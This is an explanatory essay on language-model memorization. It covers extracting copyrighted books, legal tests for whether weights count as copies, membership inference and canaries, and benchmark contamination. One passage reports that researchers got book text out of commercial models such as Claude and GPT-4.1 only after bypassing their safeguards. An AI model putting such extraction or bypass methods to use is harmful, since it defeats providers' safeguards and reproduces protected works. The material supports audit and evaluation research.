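Much less of this text would ever come out. With 100,000 tries per passage, Cooper and colleagues calculate that someone could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% when a passage may differ from the original by up to five token edits. By their measure, then, more than four-fifths of the memorized text is out of reach of exact sampling. (At the memorization threshold itself, the near-verbatim figure is lower than the exact one, 51.5% against 68.5%, but only because the researchers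 could calculate no more than a lower bound for it.)

Even these figures understate how hard extraction would be. The query budget applies to each passage separately, so covering 4,000 passages could take 400 million queries. Each prompt is the 50 tokens that come just before the passage in the book, so whoever writes the prompts would already need the novel's text.

Cooper and colleagues now call a text "extractably memorized" only if it meets two requirements. Its score must beat a threshold set by matched text from outside the training data, which stops a tester from claiming to have extracted a paragraph that the model merely repeated from the prompt. A fixed procedure must also produce the text with near certainty within a realistic budget, which excludes passages that would take far too long to sample in practice. The budget of 100,000 is only an illustration, and a stricter or looser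 one would change the percentages.

Beam search can sometimes extract a text with less computation than random sampling. It keeps a set of the most probable partial continuations and extends them all at each step, so it can find a text that is improbable but still more probable than the alternatives. With about as much computation as 20 random samples, a version of this method produced 800 candidate continuations for each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. The candidates included near-exact matches covering 17.1% of the book, almost as much as 100,000 random samples would be expected to yield. The top-ranked candidates alone covered 13.6%, and using only those avoids having to search through 800 texts for the right one.

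The same method explains how a model can reproduce a whole book. Lemley and Cooper report that throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B gives the correct next 50 tokens a probability above 95%. If a book consisted of 2,000 such passages at exactly 95% each, the probability of sampling all of it without an error would be about 10⁻⁴⁵. That tiny probability would not mean that the model had memorized little of the book. Generation probabilities are only comparable for texts of the same length, and changing a few words in a long text can greatly change its probability without making any difference to a reader.

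### Whole books from open and commercial models

Such extreme cases are rare. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The *Harry Potter* result comes from this study. Llama 3.1 70B also produced hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nearly word for word, using the same code and only the novel's first sentence. Lemley and Cooper add that two older Meta models, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, had not memorized these books to the same extent.

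Lemley and Cooper report that testing Llama models on about 0.1% of Books3, the pirated collection that supplied the books, took more than a year of GPU time. They conclude that nobody can feasibly check every work in a model's training data this way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to list the authors who should be paid.

For commercial models, outsiders generally have to rely on sampling. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the result was at least loosely similar to the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied directly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Lemley and Cooper describe the results as large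 portions of near-verbatim text, though the attempts didn't always succeed.

These results avoid the main weakness of the plot-summary experiments. A short opening phrase can't supply the wording of later chapters, so long matches must come from the model. But the researchers chose whichever settings got the most text out of each model, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see. A failure to extract text may also only mean that a filter blocked it.

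### Is a probability a copy?

Whether an improbable text is "in" a model is also a legal question. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it "for a period of more than transitory duration". If the weights are a copy of a novel, the developer may have infringed copyright by making the model, even if no user sees a line of it, and anyone who downloads the weights would also be making a copy. Lemley and Cooper add that a court could order an infringing model destroyed, though a defence such as fair use might prevent this.

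They approach the question through older technologies. A compressed photograph loses some detail but is still a copy, because the same file always produces the same picture. At the other extreme, Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if someone types them in. They place *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player reaches them, between the two. They think a court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited isn't yet fixed in the game.

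On this reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, since it reliably produces the text from a short prompt. Judging by current methods, it doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*. The difficult cases are works that a model produces only once in hundreds or thousands of tries.

Lemley and Cooper give the arguments on both sides for these. If one output in 1,000 is a passage from a novel, the other 999 aren't sitting in the weights waiting to be used, because a model small enough for one computer can't store more texts than there are atoms in the universe. It seems arbitrary to say that the one infringing output was stored and the rest were not. On the other hand, the novel's passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has one in 100 million, and only training on the novel explains the difference. They tentatively conclude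 that the law would find no copy here, only the ingredients for one. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, as he discloses, though he had no clients when the article appeared.)

The *Microsoft Word* example raises the question of how much of the text a user has to supply. Lemley and Cooper leave the information theory aside, but the amount can be calculated. Picking out a passage of probability *p* from everything else the model might write takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit when *p* is 95%, about 10 bits when it is one in 1,000, and about 70 bits when it is 10⁻²¹. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose, each with a probability of one in 16, would take 200 bits.

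So for a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* just above the threshold, the model supplies most of the information but not all of it. The most predictable passage of *The Secret of Secrets*, which the model never saw, would take about as many bits to retrieve. It would be strange to call only the first a copy. This supports Lemley and Cooper's view that a passage can count as memorized without the model containing a copy of it in the legal sense.

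Lemley and Cooper's test is whether someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Beam search may return a passage every time even if random sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 tries. Under this test, a model could therefore become a copy of a book because somebody published a better search method, even though its weights had not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer depends on the state of extraction research. As a matter of policy, they would prefer a rule about infringing outputs that actually reach people.

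Critics on both sides reject the test. The US Copyright Office has said that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy. This avoids any argument about effort but leaves open the hard question of what "contained" means.

Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization and copyright should be treated separately. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues consider extraction too dependent on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the model itself encodes a work. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system turns faint signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text.

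That answer is convincing for *Harry Potter*, where the prompt is very short. It is less convincing for a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which a tester can detect only by feeding in the passage itself. Even then, the comparison with a later book is good evidence that the weights hold information about the older one, since the tester treats both the same way. But Haviv and colleagues have a point if a copy has to be something a person could extract without already having the book.

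Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, try to turn the dispute into something that the two sides in a lawsuit could measure. They require evidence of access, meaning that the developer trained the model on the work or on something that shares its protected expression, and of similarity, meaning that someone can reconstruct that expression from the model. For similarity, the plaintiff gets the model and some prior information about the work, such as a description, and tries to rebuild it. The accusation has strength *γ* if

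$$\Pr[d(C, R(\theta)) \le \eta] \ge \gamma$$

where *C* is the work, *R*(*θ*) is the reconstruction from the model's weights *θ*, *d* measures how different the two are, and *η* is the largest difference that still counts as similar. The plaintiff may use any method, including examining the weights directly, so a text isn't safe merely because sampling would rarely produce it.

The result can depend on the prior information alone. A plaintiff who already has the full text can "reconstruct" it without using the model, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. A high *γ* is therefore evidence about the model only if the same information gives a much lower success rate without the model.

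A developer who wants to rebut the accusation has to show that no method could succeed, including methods nobody has invented yet. Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy can provide such a guarantee. This is a way of training, usually with added noise, that limits how much a few documents can affect the finished model. If the best guess without the model succeeds with probability *κ*, the chance of success with it is at most

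$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

where *ε* and *δ* set the strength of the privacy, and smaller values are stricter. With *ε* = 5, *δ* = 0.00001 and a one in a million chance of guessing, the limit is about one in 6,000. With *ε* = 50, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on mathematics abstracts and creative writing, and an image generator fine-tuned on two sets of pictures. Private training made reconstruction much less successful but somewhat reduced quality. The experiments also tested a filter that withholds an output if it is much more probable under the full model than under a model trained on half the data. The filter did little to prevent reconstruction, even when made stricter.

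The framework is useful because it makes both sides state their assumptions, but it doesn't set the values of *η* and *γ* at which a model counts as a copy. A court would still have to decide whether a one in 1,000 chance of reconstructing a chapter is enough.

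## Can anyone prove that a model was trained on a text it does not repeat?

Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, but the comparison with his later thriller revealed almost no memorized text. An author who suspected that a model had been trained on such a book, and had no list of the training data, could not confirm it by extracting passages. Testers try to settle these cases statistically with membership inference. They look for a slight rise in the probability the model assigns to a text, much too small to make the model reproduce it.

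Researchers call these tests attacks because they can reveal whose records are in a private dataset. Most of them use the model's loss on the text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, usually averaged over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a low loss is a hint that the model was trained on the text. But any competent model has a low loss on a weather report, even one that was not in its training data.

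### Training with and without the text

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by comparing the suspected model with other models. Their likelihood-ratio attack has four steps:

1. Train many models by the suspected model's recipe, each on a random sample of similar data, so that some train on the text and others don't.
2. Record every model's loss on the text.
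3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the text and another to the rest.
4. See how high each curve is at the suspected model's own loss, and divide the first height by the second.

For a text *x*, the result is

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

which is the forensic scientist's likelihood ratio with a model in place of a bloodstain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained without a text have an average loss of 3.0 on it, models trained with it average 2.9, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspected model with a loss of 2.9 gives a ratio of about 7.4. The weather report no longer causes trouble, because its loss is low in both groups.

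Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge such attacks. Earlier work mostly reported average accuracy, which can hide a complete failure to identify training examples. The team trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tried the simple loss attack on those and 25,000 others. It was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where its guess that a picture was in the training data should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right that the picture was not in the training data.

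"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" measures how many members (examples in the training data) an attack finds when it wrongly flags, say, one non-member in 1,000. An attack that identifies 0.1% of examples with certainty and guesses about the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each example is equally accurate, but only the first can support a claim that a particular example was used in training. At low false-positive rates, the paper's own attack found about ten times as many members as earlier ones.

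An outsider can't run this test on a commercial model. As with counterfactual memorization, the data and training recipe needed for Step 1 are secret, and training is expensive. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that the test usually requires dozens of models, which is prohibitive for large modern ones. Using fewer weakens the test, since *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that attacks generally did better with more reference models.

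### The world in which the developer left the text out

Zhang and colleagues argue that the obstacle is one of principle as well as cost. They imagine that a developer has collected a dataset *D* containing the text *x*, and flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training. The false-positive rate that matters in an accusation is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\text{the test flags } x\right]$$

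where *f* is a model drawn from all those that training without *x* might have produced. To estimate it, someone must train such models. For a commercial system nobody outside the company can, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no membership test on an ordinary text can prove its use in training.

Testers usually use control texts in place of the missing models. Zhang and colleagues point out that these controls can't reveal a quirk of training that causes a low loss on the suspected text alone.

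Another of their counterexamples involves *Harry Potter*. Pratyush Maini and others had proposed that an author compare a published text with unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have collected. To give this proposal ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the novels from its training data. The model will still give the real text a higher probability than a version with "Leo Osborne" in it, because it trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the book.

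To measure the false-positive rate correctly, one would have to replace Harry with Leo across the whole web, adjust everything the books have influenced, and retrain the model. Only one version was published, and no choice of drafts can remove that difference. The effect should be tiny for a parish newsletter that nobody quoted. It is largest for famous works, whose owners are also among the most likely to sue.

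### Guessing without looking at the model

Many papers had reported successful attacks on language models before this argument appeared. Three of its four authors had already shown that much of the success might have nothing to do with the models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, took eight collections of members and non-members that researchers used to evaluate attacks, and tried to tell the two groups apart without consulting any model. They beat the best published attack on all eight. Four of the comparisons show the range:

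| Collection | False-positive rate | Members found by the best attack | Members found blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages on events) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. Labeling a text a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later correctly identified 52.3% of members. A classifier based only on which words occurred in each text did far better. For the arXiv papers from all earlier months, the blind rule flagged any paper whose citations all predated 2022. Even with the one-month gap, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference deadline that month.

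Given these results, the published scores can't establish that the attacks detected any trace of training. An attack might still have picked up a real trace as well as the difference in dates, and on some collections the blind method beat the attacks by only a fraction of a point.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection meant to avoid the problem. It matches texts that OLMo 2 was trained on (members) with texts it was not trained on (non-members) by vocabulary, and by date and quality where possible. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.50. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on average, and the best of 18 attacks scored 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved scores by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attack's 0.18 advantage over guessing.

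### Where the matched comparison differs

Cooper and colleagues also use later texts as controls, so the blind baselines are relevant to their work too. Their conformal test gives a narrower guarantee than Zhang and colleagues require, because it limits false alarms across comparable unseen texts, not across retrained models.

Forensic evidence usually comes with the narrower kind of guarantee. When a jury hears that fingerprint examiners make false identifications 0.1% of the time, the figure comes from studies of other prints, not from repeated examinations of the print in the case. The researchers in those studies knew which prints came from different fingers and could choose realistic pairs, but someone testing whether a model was trained on a novel from 2005 has no supply of 2005 novels that the model hasn't seen.

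Both groups accept that a long verbatim match is evidence and that later texts are imperfect controls. Cooper and colleagues would still use the most closely matched controls available, while Zhang and colleagues think a developer can always attribute the result to the remaining differences. I think who is right depends on how large the effect is compared with the errors that poorly matched controls could cause, and a recent experiment measured both.

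Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to producing the missing comparison, a model trained in the same way but without the text in question. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B along with its training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had otherwise seen the same data in the same order.

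One document from each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents was inserted once into the training data. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure does have a detectable effect. For arXiv papers, that exposure added 0.0232 to the log-probability per token, enough to make a 50-token passage about three times as probable. But arXiv papers that neither model was trained on gained 0.0421 per token, or a factor of about eight over 50 tokens, apparently because the retrained model was trained on so many other arXiv papers. A tester without matched controls would mistake this general gain for the effect of training on a specific paper.

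By contrast, most of the memorized passages in *The Da Vinci Code* still beat the control book even after allowing for a factor of 100,000. I therefore side with Cooper and colleagues about strong memorization, where no plausible mismatch explains the result, and with Zhang and colleagues about an ordinary document that appeared once in the training data.

Even with the twin, Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify an individual document. At a 1% false-positive rate, their planned test found 3.8% of the inserted documents, so a positive result is about as informative as a 10-token match in the Wikipedia experiment. A refinement that accounts for noise in each document's score found 8.8%. Attacks that use no second model did little better than chance, with a best AUC of 0.566.

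Text is much easier to detect when the training data contains several copies of it. For arXiv papers, detection at the same false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Pooling documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted group was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when they replaced the twin with a model trained on the same data in another order, and 87 when they used the checkpoint from before the final stage instead.

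The test's result depends mostly on which texts are compared. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were never inserted into the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the test wrongly declared the papers to be training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, so a publisher with a large catalogue could not avoid this error just by testing more texts.

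### Planting something random

The alternative is to make the null hypothesis easy to simulate, which Zhang and colleagues show an owner can do by acting before the developer collects the data. A newspaper could draw a nine-digit number at random for each article and hide it in the page's code. Such a random planted string is called a canary. Later, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all billion possible numbers and ranks them. If the true number is among the *k* lowest, the test is positive, and for a canary drawn from a set *X*

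$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

where |*X*| is the number of strings in the set. If the developer never trained on the canary, the draw had no influence on the model. Whatever peculiar preferences the model has, only *k* strings can occupy its top *k* places, so a random draw lands there with probability at most *k*/|*X*|. A number ranked in the top ten out of a billion would have a false-positive rate of at most one in 100 million.

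Drawing the string at random also solves the problem of a model with a quirk. Suppose one string out of 1,000 has a low loss in half of all models trained without it. The owner has only a one in 1,000 chance of drawing that string, and whenever the quirk occurs, that string ranks first, so no other can. Averaged over draws, the owner's string still has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first by luck. The *Harry Potter* problem also goes away if the string is meaningless and hidden, because then nobody writes about it.

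The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed detections. A canary that appears once may leave too faint a trace to detect, but repeating it on every page makes it easy for the developer to notice and delete. A court would presumably also want proof that the owner drew the string at random before publishing. Canaries can't help with text the developer collected before the owner planted them, which includes most of the books in the current lawsuits.

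*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 for a canary scheme at a 1% false-positive rate, so the scheme would catch 73% of real cases. The figure comes from simulations based on earlier published results, and no one has yet tested the scheme on a real language model.

Watermarking spreads the random element throughout the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words), and the software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours green ones. In an example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a passage has 28 green tokens where chance would give about 9. The probability of this happening without a watermark is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

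That number is the chance that an unmarked passage would look watermarked. The chance that a model never trained on watermarked text would output a watermarked passage is different, because the model can copy one from its prompt. Showing that a model *trained* on watermarked text requires finding a fainter excess of green words in new text it generates. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. That share may be realistic for a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning on its outputs. But for OLMo 2 1B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, 5% would be 200 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own.

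### The order of the questions

The order of the questions in a benchmark is often arbitrary, so a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use this to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark. They split the file into blocks, compare the log-probability of each block in its published order with the average over many shuffled orders, and check whether the published order has the higher log-probability on average across blocks.

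The positive control was a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, each included between one and 100 times. The test did not detect any of the three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, but it detected all those that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In another experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

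They then tested four public models on seven benchmarks and found one small p-value, 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Among 28 independent tests, at least one result that small would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they treat it as borderline. Since the positive control shows what the test can detect, the other results are mild evidence that these models had not seen the files many times. Those results do little to rule out a single copy, or questions that were reworded or reordered in the training data.

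The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Some files number their questions or put similar ones together, and any good language model will give that order a higher probability, even if it wasn't trained on the file. As a negative control, Oren and colleagues ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers. They discarded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the test wrongly flagged that model as trained on them. The makers of a new benchmark can avoid the problem by shuffling the questions before release and announcing that they did.

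*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to the order of the training data. Developers shuffle their data, and models retain texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the probabilities a model gives to another developer's training texts rise with the texts' position in that developer's shuffled order, the model almost certainly derives from that training run. An independently trained model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it had trained on the same texts.

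The correlations are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but a tester can measure them over a million texts. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model. The model was supposedly trained on a version of its data with duplicates removed, but it matched the order of the version that still had them, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

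Working only from text that somebody has posted is harder. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the original training run with the data reshuffled. With 640 tokens of output from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, its median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06.

This is very strong evidence about whose model somebody is using. It doesn't help a novelist show that a model was trained on their novel, because the test requires an ordered list of the training data, and anyone who has that list can check it for the novel.

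### When the developer rewrites the evidence

All these tests assume that the developer trained on the text as published. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. In their set-up, the accused developer may have paraphrased its data before training. A prosecutor gives the judge a suspect text and access to the model's outputs and probabilities. The judge can't see the training data and has to set a score above which the text counts as part of it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues require a usable test to give nearly the same score to a text and to a faithful paraphrase of it.

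They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on five collections of text, then repeated this with data that other AI models had rewritten. For each stretch of prose, their software generated three paraphrases and kept the one that best combined similar meaning with different words. A harsher version also removed names, numbers and dates. The strongest of the attacks compares the model's probabilities with those of a second model. These are its averages over the five collections:

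| Fine-tuning data | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.88 | 17% |
| Paraphrased | 0.71 | 6% |
| Paraphrased, facts removed | 0.60 | 2% |

These figures are for a common kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, paraphrasing hid the training less well, and attacks still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. They argue that the test is still unreliable in this case because paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed cutoff unstable. They also report that the models learned as much from the paraphrases as from the originals. The evidence for this is weak, because fine-tuning on the originals raised the models' marks on questions about the material by only 1.7 points out of 100.

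Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference can't stand alone as evidence in a copyright case. I think their results support this more clearly when the test is used to clear a developer than when it is used to accuse one. Paraphrasing makes the test miss texts that the developer used, but it doesn't create false positives for developers who never used them. In the table, a positive result is about 17 times as likely if the developer trained on the original as if it never used the text, and about 6 times as likely if it trained on a paraphrase. A negative result is almost no evidence of innocence in either case. Paraphrasing would also defeat most canaries, since a rewritten article is unlikely to keep its hidden number. Ertan and colleagues cite evidence that repeated paraphrasing can evade watermark-based audits too.

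Courts may often have better evidence than the model's behaviour. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a dispute over training on books, the judge relied on documents and the company's admissions and used no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

### Testing thousands of texts at once

A publisher is more likely to test a whole catalogue than a single book, and the share of accusations that are wrong then depends on how many of the texts were in the training data, as well as on the test's false-positive rate. Banaei and colleagues calculate the effect for their planned test at a 1% false-positive rate. If half the candidates are training documents, 79% of the flagged ones are too. If 5% are, the figure is 17%, and if 0.2% are, it is under 1%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found the same weakness in Carlini and colleagues' attack. The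 attack's precision fell from near-perfect to much lower when training documents were rare among the candidates and the models were well trained. The paper recommends using the attack to rank texts by suspicion more than to identify training documents.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling the share of wrong accusations directly. It adapts the false discovery rate, a measure from 1995 that medical researchers use when they screen many treatments. The standard procedure sorts the *m* candidates by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last position *i* at which

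$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

It then flags every candidate up to that position. If the p-values are valid and independent, on average at most a share *q* of the flagged texts will be false positives.

With 1,000 texts and *q* = 5%, a publisher who wants to name a single text needs a p-value no higher than 0.00005. To name 20, the publisher needs the twentieth-smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.001. The procedure is more lenient when there are many strong results because a few errors among them matter less. A conformal test therefore needs at least 19,999 controls to name one text out of 1,000, but only 999 to name 20.

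Banaei and colleagues applied this procedure to their inserted documents with *q* = 5%. The planned test flagged none of them, even when half the candidates were members. The refined test flagged 54 of the 4,832 inserted documents, along with 3 that had not been inserted. Comparing each document only with controls from its own source raised the number of inserted documents flagged to 1,265, with 36 false positives. Short StackExchange posts were much easier to identify than arXiv papers. When only 5% of the candidates were members, the same-source comparison flagged five documents.

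## When does a success show that a model has a capability?

A model that answers a question correctly may have the skill being tested, or it may have guessed, remembered the answer or had help. If someone fine-tuned it just before the test, that may have taught it the skill. As with memorized text, a tester can measure these possibilities with a negative control, by running the same procedure on something that lacks the skill, such as a random guesser, and counting the successes.

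### Luck

Researchers often give a model several tries at a problem and count the problem as solved if any try succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for sampling a rare passage.

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass@k from *n* samples, of which *c* are correct. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* gives a figure that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced a set of hand-written programming problems called HumanEval, uses an unbiased estimator instead:

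$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible choices of *k* samples that include no correct sample. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and *k* is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The first formula with *p* = 0.2 gives 67%.

Extra tries help reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. On one HumanEval problem, an early OpenAI model had a 0.5% chance of passing the tests in one try and a 39% chance of passing at least once in 100 tries. But extra tries also help a guesser. Someone who guesses blindly on a four-option question is right 25% of the time in one try, and right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. If a model that knows the answer always gives it, a correct answer on a single try is 4 times as likely from that model as from a guesser, while at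 least one correct answer in ten tries is only 1.06 times as likely. Ten tries are still useful if the tester counts every answer, since a guesser gets six or more right only about 2% of the time.

*INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason. Small sets of possible numerical answers cause the same problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-weight model a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. The model solved every problem within 8,192 tries, but picking evenly at random among the 30 answers would solve about 99% of them within 128 tries. They propose reporting Cover@*τ*, the share of problems on which at least a proportion *τ* of the tries succeed. Random guessing scores badly on this measure once *τ* exceeds the chance of guessing correctly.

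Programs and proofs are different because nearly every random string of code is wrong and a computer can check each attempt. If one of 1,000 attempts passes a thorough set of tests, luck is a poor explanation. A user with the same tests could also run the model 1,000 times and keep the program that works. The same success rate would be useless on a question without a checker, because the user couldn't tell which of the 1,000 answers was right.

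Mathematics problems with numerical answers fall in between. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their models solved less than 5% of the time. On the school problems in GSM8K, a base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, a harder competition, it did so for five of six.

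### A remembered answer

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, has to change the code, and the result is graded by tests the agent can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the set. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

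That success is evidence of memory because the task was unfair. OpenAI also probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

To find out how much of a score memory could explain, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions from the same test along with their answers, none of which were in the prompt. In one HumanEval problem it even reproduced the misspelling "examble". Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the model leaked 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, another of the 20 benchmarks. The researchers then recalculated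 the scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but the second column isn't an estimate of ability. ERNIE may well be able to solve many problems whose solutions it has also memorized, even though its HumanEval score drops from 100 to under 4. Recalculated scores can also be too high, because the recalculation misses answers that a model remembers without ever writing out the question.

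Even when a model recites a test question, a control is needed to show that it had seen the question before. All four models apparently leaked between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test whose questions come in nearly identical pairs. A model that has one sentence of a pair in its prompt can produce the other without having seen it before.

Another approach is to rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the problem descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions alone lowered scores by at most 2 points.

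Rewriting might make the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the rewriting. This is the right control, but with so few successes, chance could hide a drop as large as the one on the older tasks. The model lost about a quarter of its successes there, which would be only four or five tasks here.

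Part of the drop on the older tasks also comes from losing ordinary knowledge rather than from cheating. Some of the projects, such as the web framework Django, are very widely used, and a programmer hired to fix Django would be expected to know where things are. Renaming everything removes that knowledge along with any memorized fixes.

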